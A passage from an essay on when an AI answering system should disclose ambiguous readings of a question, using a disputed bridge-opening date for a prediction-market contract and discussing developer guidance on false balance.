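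Listing rival answers can also mislead people when the sources are clear. Suppose walkers and cars had both crossed on 30 May, the press and the city agreed on that date, and one blogger insisted on 2 June. A disclosure that gave the blogger's date equal space would make a settled question look open, and a trader might pay for a pointless challenge.

Developers have rules against this. In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks for balance where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, but it warns against false balance and expects a plain answer when the evidence is clear. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models to give views attention in proportion to their support. Both rules are sensible for controversial subjects, but the meaning of a word like "opens" isn't controversial until money depends on it,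 so a model could follow both and never mention the cars.

More generally, the system should disclose a choice in its answer if a competent reader with the same sources and instructions could reasonably have chosen differently and that would have changed the answer. Otherwise, it should keep the choice only in the record.

The rule requires somebody to decide which readings are reasonable. An operator could make this decision less arbitrary by showing a sample of past questions to independent readers and setting a cut-off, such as counting a reading as reasonable if at least one reader in ten adopts it. The cut-off would be another choice, but it would be public and fixed in advance.

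Under this rule, the system wouldn't mention the blogger, because no competent reader would believe one unsupported post over both the press and the city. It would mention the cars to anyone who had bet on the contract. But if somebody asked on 31 May whether she could walk across the Alder Bridge, the system should just say yes, because her question makes clear which meaning of "open" she needs.
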